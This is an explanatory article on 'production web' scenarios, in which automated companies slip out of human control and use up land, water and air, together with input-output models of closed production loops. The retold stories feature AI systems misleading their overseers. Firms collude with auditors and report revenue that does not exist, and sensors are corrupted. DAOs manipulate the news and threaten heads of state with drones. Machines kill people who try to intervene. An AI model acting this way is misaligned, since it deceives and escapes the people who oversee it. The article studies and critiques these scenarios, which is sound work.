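# Production-web scenarios: how automated companies could use up resources that people need

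## The production-web story and where it came from

A production web is a network of automated companies that together make everything they need to keep operating and growing. In research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the term is associated with a scenario in which companies without human staff trade with one another, expand, and over time use up the land, water and air that people need. Nobody in the scenario sets out to attack humanity. The name comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Andrew Critch, an AI researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, posted on the online forum LessWrong in March 2021. He wrote it for people who already think about whether AI could end human life.

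A "multipolar" world has several AI-equipped powers, rather than the single one in a "unipolar" world. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe to which many AI-equipped actors contribute, with none controlling the others or causing it alone. Critch told his story in four versions. He labelled the first, version 1a, "management first", and the other three are variations on it.

### Version 1a

The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies use it to build "management assistants", software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can supervise their staff directly and even resolve conflicts, which leaves the managers with very little to do.

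The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge of their decisions start to fall behind, which puts strong pressure on them to automate too. An automated firm is one whose AI systems and robots make its decisions and do its work. It counts as automated whoever legally owns it, which matters because the companies in the story keep their human boards throughout.

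As companies approach full automation, they finish work faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. Mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy by trading with one another. Critch leaves implicit why they favor each other, but speed is the obvious reason, since a supplier that can answer at once has an advantage over one that has to call a meeting. A new generation of "precision manufacturing" companies joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. At this point the web can run without input from outside companies. One member then develops an "engineer-assistant" that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the web's companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with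 very generous retirement packages.

Loosely speaking, each company maximizes production in its own industry. More precisely, it pursues goals encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom. Nobody can tell from the parameters whether those goals include keeping rivers drinkable.

For a good while, life improves. The web's companies sell people many goods and services at very low prices. But human-run banks slow the companies down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators, who were already struggling to understand how anyone could produce so much so cheaply, lose the trail of ordinary payments that they need for audits. Board members are worried and overwhelmed, and they cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Going to court does not help either, because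 American courts rely heavily on the consumer welfare standard in antitrust cases. Under that standard, they judge harm mainly by what consumers pay and what they get for it, and these consumers are getting a lot at low prices.

Eventually everyone agrees that the companies have been optimizing for something other than human survival. By then their facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for people to stop them. The companies no longer need to keep humans content, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. Resources that people need to live, but that machines can largely do without, then run down until people can no longer survive. Critch's examples are arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

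Critch spends most of the story on how people lose control of the companies and only one sentence on the depletion of resources. He does not say which industry drains the water, what it uses the oxygen for, or how fast any of this could happen. Even if his account of losing control is persuasive, the story does not argue that depletion would follow.

### No attacker and no plot

In a more familiar kind of AI catastrophe, one system becomes far more capable than everyone else and seizes power. In a variant, several AI systems conspire against people. Both require a system or group of systems to decide to remove human control as a means to its ends. Version 1a requires no such decision. Its companies coordinate through ordinary contracts about things like building sites and electricity. Some force is involved, since the facilities are "well-defended" by the time people want them closed, but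 Critch does not explain who defends them or with what.

Critch explains humanity's extinction in the story in two ways. The first is that it resulted from the combined behaviour of many agents, each of which played a significant part but none of which was primarily responsible. The second is that competitive pressure to produce more caused people to lose control and then die out. He considers these explanations compatible, but they point to different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human marginalization and extinction. The second suggests reducing the pressure and building more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. If the threat were a single power-seeking AI, correcting or switching off that system might be enough. In a production web, if a government closes one steel company, its customers buy from another. Critch therefore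 calls the web a "robust agent-agnostic process", his term for a social process that tends to reach the same result whichever actors carry out its steps.

It is less clear how the story relates to AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems behave as people want. Intent alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what the person or body it acts for wants. Critch uses "aligned" in roughly this narrow sense when he describes systems that do what their users want and still bring about a sacrifice of long-term values. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long research agenda he wrote with David Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal, uses a wider definition, in which an aligned system behaves in accordance with the values of some other entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity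 as a whole. By this definition, a company's software could be aligned with its board but not with humanity. In version 1a people conclude that the companies' objectives were at odds with the long-term existence of humankind, which is a failure of alignment with humanity as a whole. The story leaves open whether the board of any given company got what it asked for.

### Where the idea came from

Most of the ideas in the story are older than 2021, and Critch credits several of his predecessors. The oldest is Philip K. Dick's short story *Autofac*, which the SF Encyclopedia dates to the November 1955 issue of *Galaxy*. During a world war, an institute has set up a planet-wide network of automatic factories and given it first claim on raw materials. Five years on, the war is over, but trucks still deliver milk, clothes and razor blades, and the network has already used up half a dozen basic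 minerals. The survivors ask it to stop and learn that it will do so only once outside production matches its own, which can never happen because the network controls all the production equipment.

The survivors trick two factories that are short of tungsten into fighting over a pile of it. The fighting spreads, deliveries stop, and the settlements sink into near-barbarism. A surviving level deep under one ruined factory is shooting out pellets of tiny machines that build new factories.

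Two elements of Dick's story reappear in Critch's post: machinery that exhausts the planet without malice, and people who depend on it too much to switch it off easily. Critch notes the strong resemblance alongside the fastest version of his scenario. Dick's story has no companies, prices or market competition. A central planner designed the network, and each factory has its own territory. Dick's machines also go wrong in nearly the opposite way from Critch's, because they will not stop providing for people, whereas the production web gradually does.

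Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, added the market to the story. He raised the idea of an "ascended economy" in a *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of emulated human minds, and expanded on it in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) after readers objected. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement makes business sense. If an investment fund run by an algorithm also replaces the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between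 similar companies, the company is as busy as before but none of its work is done for people.

Alexander also gave the smallest possible example of a closed production loop, a set of industries whose outputs cover all their own inputs, with no human labour or purchases required. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted either product. He then raised an objection to his own example. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so every company should trace back to some human want unless a loop forms by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for a pointless loop on purpose. He also thought humans should remain the stockholders of last resort, though he questioned whether this was right. He still worried about drift.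 If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer is slightly off from what the next one wants, the hundredth could be very far from what people want.

In Critch's story, competition drives the outcome, so it doesn't require an accident like the one in Alexander's. The ecologist Pueyo had already centred his argument on competition in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), although Critch does not include the paper in his list of forerunners. Pueyo criticizes a literature that sorts future superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at virtually everything) into friendly and hostile kinds according to its programmed goals. He supposes that engineers have solved the technical side of aligning those goals, and that the technology is used in an economy with very few political limits on markets. Firms cannot put money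 into growth if they pay it out in wages, dividends or taxes, so firms that pay out less tend to outgrow the rest. At the extreme, the surviving firms have no effective human owners.

These firms are selfish in their effects, though no programmer chose selfishness for them. Pueyo grants that they might cooperate over shared shortages, but sees no reason why they would leave resources for people when doing so brought them no growth. (He has a further argument, that firms' own investment could replace human demand.)

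Critch and Krueger then included the idea in a catalogue of AI risks, as Type 2b, "Economic displacement of humans". Their sketch starts with idealists who launch autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Such corporations later move into mining, oil and forestry. If some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity loses its trade leverage because it has nothing left to offer that would make the corporations change course. Dick and Alexander don't include this step, which explains why human wishes would stop influencing the corporations even if every market kept working normally. Critch and Krueger credit the underlying argument to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing.

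They call an economy like this "prepotent", meaning that it transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans can stop it. They expect its side effects to be hazardous by default, because people can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions. They allow that the leading corporations might instead coordinate to provide people with something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce. Because no single human institution would have decided to deploy the machine economy, they also worry that nobody would have taken charge of making it safe.

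Version 1a mostly describes how the situation in that sketch comes about. Critch adds the management software that starts the process, the cheap goods that keep courts and customers from objecting, and the boards that can no longer understand their own companies.

### A thought experiment

None of these texts is a forecast. Pueyo labels his argument a thought experiment and calls the uncertainty vast. Critch and Krueger say they are not predicting the catastrophes they describe. Alexander concludes that the future will not look like his ascended economy, because he expected superintelligence to arrive in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. Critch goes somewhat further, claiming that a few processes of this kind could threaten human existence as automation improves, but he offers the story to illustrate the problem and gives no probability for it.

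A story like this can show that a set of events is consistent. If each step in version 1a is possible, then a world in which no AI system ever tried to seize power could still end badly, and so could one in which no company broke a law. This matters because much safety work consists of checking systems one at a time. The story also breaks a vague worry into separate claims about software, trade, law and natural resources that people can test.

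The story cannot show that its events are likely. Added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable, since every added step is another thing that has to happen. Someone who gives each of six independent steps a four-in-five chance should give the whole sequence only about one in four. A story also cannot establish a physical quantity. A writer can just as easily say that the oxygen runs out whether the atmosphere holds enough for a decade of heavy industry or for a million years of it.

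Critch partly answers the point about probability. Other versions of the story, with the steps in a different order or carried out by different actors, reach the same ending, so that ending is more likely than any one version. But adding versions doesn't make an assumption they all share any more likely.

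## The versions compared and the assumptions they share

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains three variations on version 1a, which keep much of its wording but change particular steps. Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later included a revised version in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide harms from AI. Grey and Segerie retold the story for a textbook on AI safety in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, published a closely related story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it.

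In the table, "human-critical resources" are things like the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that run out in version 1a.

| Version | First work to go | Money | Governments | Pace | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Digital currencies replace banks | Lose the paper trail | Most of the web's workers gone in a few years; depletion undated | Human-critical resources run out and people die |
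| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Automated banks | Demand reports, then compete to relax the rules | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1d | Deal-making | An invented digital currency | React slowly; nuclear powers disarm, some under threat | Factories spread from early in year two; depletion undated | As in 1a |
| Critch and Russell | Management | Not specified | Audit, but learn little | Machines can do almost any job in a few years; depletion undated | Costly shutdown, war or extinction |
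| Grey and Segerie | Pricing and purchasing | Not specified | Pass laws and sign treaties, which fail | Automated suppliers cluster within months; the rest undated | Left open |
| Christiano | Factories, warehouses, shipping and construction | AI systems direct investment | Regulate with success for a time | About three years | People are dead or powerless |

### Critch's other versions

In version 1b, the breakthrough is software that writes code from plain-language instructions. Engineers find that it can run their projects, and companies replace technical staff, sometimes up to the chief technology officer. Companies still have to make deals, so some use it to create negotiating software. Managers are replaced last, when one company builds a "manager-assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. After that, the story is the same as in 1a.

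Version 1c changes what banks and governments do. In 1a the companies escape oversight partly by leaving the banking system, which banks or regulators might seem able to prevent. In 1c some banks automate, and the companies stay with them. Governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose influence. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. So 1c has competition between countries as well as between companies, and the competition between countries defeats the reporting rules.

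Events move much faster in version 1d. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a currency called GasCoin and releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that find business opportunities online, broker deals by email and take a cut. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO buys control of large real-estate companies and builds free solar-powered homes, reaching 100,000 houses a day by the end of the first year. Housing prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars or yachts to keep them from pressing for regulation.

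In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If none ran out of resources, a single factory would become about 60 million within ten days, so the supply of materials would matter almost immediately. The three DAOs divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting each other.

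Version 1d doesn't fit well with the idea of a catastrophe without an attacker. DAOs choose the news that people read to make themselves look good, and lethal drones are sent to some heads of state to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons. Many people would call that a seizure of power, even though several organizations take part and none of them sets out to kill everyone.

### The retellings

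Critch and Russell number their version Story 1b, although it follows Critch's 1a more closely than his 1b. The main change is to the companies' goals. In 1a, each company loosely speaking maximizes production. In the 2023 version, each pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders. This is more realistic, since few executives care about output for its own sake. But it makes the ending harder to explain, because software that imitates executives might also pick up their caution about lawsuits and bad publicity, and a company pursuing status among people would have some reason to keep people around. Perhaps the software would drop that caution once courts and customers had no power over it, but Critch and Russell don't work this out.

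They also leave more room for people to act at the end. As farmland, water and oxygen run down and the climate deteriorates, people have to agree on when and how to physically stop the companies. In the best case they succeed but face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case they fight a war against the companies, or die out before they can organize a defence.

Grey and Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, start from machines already in use, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. In their scenario, companies automate one department at a time. Where robots aren't good enough yet, software hires people through gig platforms and sends them instructions by phone, such as which boxes to move and by what route. Including gig workers is a useful addition because it lets a company hand over its decisions to software well before robots can do all of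 its physical work.

Grey and Segerie also give an example of how speed would lead automated companies to trade mainly with each other. A steel manufacturer's software requests quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Automated suppliers answer in seconds and the others take hours or days, so within months the manufacturer buys only from automated ones.

People then try several times to regain control. Chief executives who insist on human approval lose deals to faster rivals. Governments pass laws that require human oversight, and companies threaten to move abroad or turn into DAOs with no fixed location. Other countries offer them tax breaks, since the companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. International agreements fail because any country that cheats gains a large advantage. Meanwhile, several governments tax and redistribute heavily, so most people live well. Grey and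 Segerie allow for an ending in either sudden disaster or gradual decline, and they don't describe anyone running out of water or air.

In Christiano's story, society is far more competent. AI systems run factories and shipping, design new factories and decide which companies to fund. People soon lose the ability to judge a factory design on its merits, so they judge it by results, such as whether its products sell. Problems appear early, and people fix them. For example, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond by penalizing systems for fraud discovered later, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. When drones threaten to become untraceable weapons, new rules make someone responsible for every attack.

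These fixes work for years, but they train the systems to prevent any report of a problem. While people understand the sensors, preventing reports is nearly the same as preventing problems. Later, machines build and maintain the sensors, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace their own training data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

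Christiano didn't think things would go exactly this way. In his story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story takes about three years to go from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity (runaway technological change). He guessed that it would really take between 3 and 30 years, and he thought a slower pace would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

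Christiano's story addresses the obvious objection that people would notice trouble in the production web and correct it. In his story, people make corrections repeatedly, until they can no longer check them. But the story doesn't support Critch's ending, because Christiano's machines kill people to protect their good reports, and resource depletion plays no part.

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven such stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals differ from what people want. The production web is slow and has many actors, and version 1d, which Clarke and Martin call "Flash economy", is a fast counterpart. They attribute the failure in both to "outer" misalignment, meaning that developers trained the systems towards the wrong objective. Christiano's machines at least try to make the world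 look good to people, whereas the production web's companies maximize something like output and don't seek human approval, so Clarke and Martin rank the companies' objectives as further from what people want.

Clarke and Martin put more weight on bad objectives than Critch does, since he treats competition as the background force in every version. They also define a takeover by who makes the most important decisions, so a production web would count as one even before anyone ran short of water. They cite a survey in which AI safety and governance researchers attributed about half the risk of existential catastrophe from AI to three other scenarios on Clarke and Martin's list. The survey had no separate entry for the production web, so it doesn't show how likely researchers thought that scenario was.

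### Whether the outcome is robust

Critch used his variations to illustrate his idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front tend to choose the route, but who is at the front can change along the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI, so that aligning or closing one company could be harder than changing the conditions under which they all operate.

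Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles like producer and consumer explain the major decisions in such a process better than the particular firms that fill them. To understand a failure, he would look at whether the market has monopolies, how it is regulated and whether unions exist.

Critch also claims that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects things when they drift off course, as a thermostat does with temperature. He thinks competition is the control loop in the production web, because a company that keeps slow human managers loses business until it automates or closes. If he is right, we can predict that companies will replace people even if we don't know whether managers or engineers will go first.

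This argument works better for automation than for depletion. Losing customers to faster suppliers would push a slow company to automate, but it's less clear what would push a company to drain a river. If using the water made products cheaper, companies that used it would outcompete those that didn't, and the control loop would apply. If a company had no use for the water, or could recycle it at little cost, competition wouldn't push it either way. Critch cites policy research which found that competition over safety standards has sometimes raised them, and that its effects are likely to vary by industry. So even a strong competitive loop could have different results in steel and in farming.

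The story doesn't depend on managers being automated first, as version 1b shows, or on companies abandoning banks, as version 1c shows. Objecting only to those details is therefore not enough to reject the story.

The four versions are much weaker evidence on whether the outcome is robust, because Critch kept the most important assumptions fixed. In all four, companies that automate beat companies that don't, the web becomes able to operate without outsiders, and attempts to stop it come too late. All four also end with the same sentence about land, water and oxygen. Critch writes that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, only that they eventually do. But whether they would fall behind is one of the main things a sceptic would dispute.

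One LessWrong reviewer, who considered the post among the most important on its subject, made the related criticism that almost all the scenarios rely on an "efficiency assumption": a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The reviewer objected that large organizations can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these difficulties.

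A better test would change one of the fixed assumptions and see whether people still die out. For example, a large country could keep its rules and stay rich, or the web could stop growing after it doubles in size. The later retellings do this only partly. Grey and Segerie let people try more remedies, and Christiano lets the remedies work for years, but in both retellings the writers decide that the remedies eventually fail. The stories also aren't independent, since Grey and Segerie adapted Critch's work and Christiano credits a community that had been refining such stories together.

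### Six assumptions

Critch and Russell reduce their version to four steps. First, AI spreads while it helps its users. Second, people gradually hand over control, because companies gain speed by automating internally and by preferring to trade with other fully automated companies. Third, people can't agree on when or how much to slow this down. Fourth, once the companies have formed a closed production loop, neither production nor consumption gives them an incentive to protect people, and they eventually become harmful.

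The last step moves too quickly. A company with no incentive to protect people may simply leave them alone. For it to kill them without meaning to, it has to take or spoil something they need, on a scale that leaves too little. The summary therefore needs some further assumptions, and the full list has six:

1. Production can close without people. Automated firms can supply everything they need to keep running and growing, with no human workers or customers.
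2. Firms drift from their owners' interests. Their AI systems come to pursue something else, and the owners fail to correct them.
3. Competition removes firms that provide for people. Firms that spend money on human needs lose ground to firms that don't.
4. Resources leave human use. Automated firms buy, occupy or pollute the land, energy, water and air that people depend on.
5. Growth is large enough to exhaust those resources. The machine sector, meaning all automated firms and their equipment taken together, becomes big enough to leave people with too little.
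6. Nobody stops it in time.

Either drift or competition could be enough on its own for the story to work. People could lose out even in an economy with little competition if firms drift badly enough. Pueyo's argument relies instead on competition, which could be harsh enough to make firms abandon people even though their software did exactly what their owners asked. Christiano's story relies mainly on drift, with rivalry between the United States and China making it hard to stop. Critch's versions use both.

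Drift and competition each have to be stronger when the other is absent. Without competition, drift has to affect nearly all the important firms, because any that still served people could go on growing food and supplying water. Without drift, firms would still obey their owners, who need to eat and could order them to set aside farmland. Competition would then have to strip the owners of their wealth, or make each owner unwilling to give that order while rivals refused to. The two can also reinforce each other, since a firm rushing to keep up with rivals has a reason to skip the checks that would reveal drift.

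The other four assumptions are all necessary for Critch's ending, though some matter more for certain resources. Without a closed production loop, firms could still do enormous damage, but their output would falter as they lost the workers and customers they relied on. Firms can take land out of human use by buying it, so people could go hungry even while the land was still fertile. Nobody can buy up the atmosphere, so to deprive people of oxygen the machine sector would have to physically consume or contaminate an enormous quantity of it. The assumption about growth therefore matters much more for air than for farmland. The speed of growth also affects how much time people have to respond. Governments that would be helpless against version 1d's factories might cope with a web that took a century to reach the same size.

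Because drift and competition can replace each other, the story needs only one of them, along with the other four assumptions. That makes it somewhat more likely than if it needed all six. If each assumption independently has the same illustrative four-in-five chance as before, the story's probability rises from about 26% to about 39%. But the assumptions aren't independent. Robots good enough to close the production loop would probably also speed up growth, which would leave less time for anyone to stop it.

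## Whether automated companies could produce without human workers or customers

The story first assumes that companies can keep producing without human workers or customers. Economists have been able to state such a claim exactly since the 1930s, when they began to describe whole economies in tables showing what each industry takes from the others. Wassily Leontief's Nobel lecture, *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), describes an economy as a system of interdependent processes, each of which uses certain inputs and produces certain outputs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1973) awarded him its prize in economics for developing this approach, which is called input-output analysis.

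Leontief's examples of processes are steelmaking, the education of the young and the running of a family household. An input-output table can treat the household as another industry, which takes in food and housing and supplies work. To find out whether a group of industries needs people, we can remove the household and check whether the other industries can still function. The group forms a closed production loop if, without the household, it makes at least as much of every input as it uses up, apart from what it takes directly from nature, such as ore, sunlight, water and land.

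### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy makes only energy and machines, and production uses up these amounts:

| To make | Energy used up | Machines used up |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of energy | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One machine | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the companies start with 4 units of energy and 3 machines, they can finish the round with 8 units of energy and 6 machines. Producing the 8 units of energy uses 1.6 units of energy and 2.4 machines, and producing the 6 machines uses 2.4 units of energy and 0.6 machines, which adds up to what the companies started with. If they reinvest everything, they have 16 units of energy and 12 machines after the next round.

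In this mix of goods, inputs always equal half of output. This ratio, 0.5, is the table's largest eigenvalue, and the growth factor is one divided by it, or 2. If the largest eigenvalue were 1, the industries could only replace what they used. If it were above 1, they would shrink however the companies organized production.

The Hawkins-Simon condition gives a quicker test of whether industries can produce a surplus. With two industries, each must use less than one unit of its own product per unit it makes. The shares they have left after their own use, multiplied together, must also exceed the amounts they take from each other per unit, multiplied together. In this example, the energy industry has 0.8 of each unit left and the machine industry has 0.9. The example passes because 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72, while 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12. It would fail if each unit of energy wore out two machines instead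 of 0.3 of one, because 2 × 0.4 is 0.8, which is more than 0.72.

This economy has no human workers to feed and no outside customers. If people take a share *c* of all output each round without giving anything back, the companies can reinvest only the rest, so the growth factor becomes 2(1 − *c*). With a quarter going to people, the economy grows by half each round. With half going to people, it stays the same size, and with 60% it shrinks by a fifth each round. After ten rounds, the economy has grown about 1,000-fold if people take nothing and about 58-fold if they take a quarter. That gap matters later, when companies that provide for people have to compete with companies that don't.

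Real economies have many goods and several ways of making each. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, John von Neumann (1945) showed that such an economy still has a single maximum rate of balanced growth, which depends only on the available technology, and that the interest rate equals this growth rate. He accounted for machines that last for years by treating a partly worn machine as a separate good, produced alongside the main product. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model makes no distinction between producers and consumers.

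A loop grows faster when it has more ways to make things and fewer kinds of things it must make for itself. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* studies large economies with random input and output tables. Growth exceeded the ratio of average output to average input once there were more technologies than goods. As the number of technologies rose further, the fastest-growing economies consumed fewer kinds of goods and put all of the others back into production. Real industries aren't random, so this doesn't predict how an automated economy would behave, but it suggests that a loop would close more easily if companies could simplify what they make.

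Von Neumann's model can show whether a loop like the production web is able to grow, but not how fast it would grow or when it would run short of land or water. A "round" in the model has no fixed length, so doubling every round could mean doubling every month or every twenty years. Von Neumann also assumed that natural resources could expand without limit.

### An input that only people can supply

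Suppose that making each unit of energy and each machine takes an hour of repair work that no robot can do, and that keeping a worker alive takes 0.1 units of energy per hour worked. Von Neumann assumed that labour, like natural resources, could expand without limit, and he counted workers' necessities as inputs. On those assumptions, repair work would only slow the loop down, raising the largest eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering the growth factor from 2 to about 1.67.

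But companies can't manufacture people. If workers can supply only 700 hours a round, output in the same mix stops at 400 units of energy and 300 machines. Producing that much uses up only 270 units of energy, including 70 for the workers, and 150 machines, so the companies have a large surplus that they can't turn into growth. Any company that wants to expand has to hire workers away from the others, so wages rise and people get a share of the surplus. A single input that only people can supply therefore limits the size of the machine sector and gives people bargaining power.

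Automation raises the limit that human labor places on production. If robots take over 99% of the repair work, the same people can keep 100 times as much production going, and an economy that doubles each round would reach the new limit within seven rounds. Production on that scale might exhaust some resources, so the scenario may not require production to be fully independent of people. The remaining workers could still stop production by refusing to work, if they acted together and companies couldn't replace them in time.

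Human work can also be hard to see from any one factory, so the right test of closure is the total human work along the whole supply chain. In the example, the machine maker's own staff put in one hour per machine, but supplying one machine to an outside buyer takes two hours in total, because the energy and machines used to make it also took work. If the machine maker then automated its own factory completely, each machine would still depend on 40 minutes of human work at the energy companies.

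### Whether the companies would run out of customers

Companies also need to sell what they make, and people who have lost their wages can't buy much. Companies that automated everyone's jobs would therefore destroy their own markets, which might seem to end the scenario early. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask in *The AI Layoff Trap* why companies that foresee this wouldn't limit automation.

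In the basic model, identical companies in one industry each decide what fraction of their tasks to automate. Automating a task with AI saves money, but each additional task is harder to automate. Displaced workers recover only part of their lost income and spend less on the industry's products, which lowers sales for every company. Every company knows this in advance.

As an example of the trap, suppose seven companies pay workers $100 per task and could use AI for $30. Automating a task would save $70, before the cost of fitting AI into the business. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income and would have spent half of the lost $70 on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. The company that automates bears only a seventh of that, or $5. If the cost of fitting in AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each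 company automates the 65% of its tasks for which that cost is below $65. If the companies decided together, they would count the whole $35 and automate only 35%.

All the companies do worse as a result. Compared with no automation, profits rise by about $1.60 per task at 65% automation but by about $6.10 at 35%. A company that holds back alone still loses sales when its rivals automate, and it misses out on the savings. Talking to the other companies doesn't help, because automating more is the better choice whatever they do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation, $30 per task in this example, would fix the problem. A universal basic income would give people more to spend, but it wouldn't change how much each company gains from automating one more task.

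So the loss of customers doesn't stop companies from automating, even when they all foresee it. Whether it would stop them from growing depends on who else could buy their products. In the basic model, demand comes from workers and from a fixed amount of other spending. Owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the money companies pay for AI doesn't come back to them as orders. Companies in the model also don't buy from each other or invest in new factories.

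Pueyo argues that if people received minimal wages and no profits, or if the economy had no people, demand would mostly consist of companies' own investment. He says this would serve no purpose, but competition would still favour the companies that grew fastest. The two-industry example shows how this could work. If a unit of energy and a machine each cost $1, each takes 50 cents' worth of inputs to make, so both companies double their money every round by selling to each other. They never run out of customers, because each needs the other's output for the next round.

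An extension of the AI layoff model suggests the same thing, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't put it this way. In the extension, owners spend part of their profits on the industry's products, and enough of this spending can remove the incentive to automate too much. With the numbers above, owners would have to spend half their profits. The same amount of spending adds equally to the industry's sales whether an owner buys a yacht or a company buys a machine, as long as the industry makes both. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show that owners could never spend enough if each automated task cost the industry more in sales than it saved, which is when the damage is greatest. But this limit depends on the model having no growth, since expanding companies can borrow to invest more than their current profits.

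Which argument applies depends on what the companies make. Suppose a third industry makes bread, which only people eat. If people can't pay for it, nobody will, because energy companies and machine makers have no use for bread. In von Neumann's model, a good that nobody needs has a price of zero, and companies don't run processes that lose money, so they stop baking, as in the layoff trap. Production of energy and machines keeps growing, as in Pueyo's argument.

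If automation destroyed wages before automated companies were buying much from each other, lost sales could reduce investment as well. Household spending makes up more than half of GDP in most rich countries, and much of today's investment goes into serving those households. Suppliers of steel and electricity would lose orders from car makers and supermarkets long before they gained enough orders from robot factories to replace them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the outcome would be worse in a model with many industries, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. That is plausible early on, but such a model would also have to include what automated companies buy from each other. Pueyo considers it unclear whether an economy grows fastest when each company tries to grow as fast as it can.

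The gradual transition in Critch's story avoids most of this problem, because the companies already sell enough to each other by the time people can no longer pay.

Alexander objects that nobody would deliberately pay for a pointless loop, but a loop may not look pointless to its owners while it grows. If their investment doubles each round, waiting one more round before spending gives them twice as much to spend, so they may reasonably keep reinvesting. Each owner can plan to spend the money eventually, but that plan depends on the companies handing it over when asked.

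### Whether they would stop trading with people

Even if companies could manage without people, they might choose not to, because two sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can make ten parts or do five repairs in an hour, while a person can make one part or do two repairs. In the time the robot takes to do one repair, it could make two parts. If the robot's owner gives a person one part for each repair, the owner saves one part per repair, and the person gets two parts an hour instead of making one.

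But the person can't keep doing the work unless two parts an hour is enough to live on, no matter how much the owner would gain from it. Trade with people therefore lasts only while their work is worth more to a company than the cost of keeping them alive.

Pueyo gives some reasons why automated companies might still use human workers. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need scarce materials that are hard to recover once scattered. If those materials ran short, intelligent machines could become expensive, and people might be cheaper for work that didn't need great strength or intelligence. There would also be a large supply of people to begin with. He concludes that companies wouldn't necessarily stop using human labour, although he expects them to drive wages down to the minimum people need to survive and work.

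Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about trade. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among people and AI agents, who all care about what they can get in the long run. A buyer gets its money back only if the seller buys from it in return. With two agents, stable outcomes include trade only if each agent gets at least twice as much per dollar from the other as from itself.

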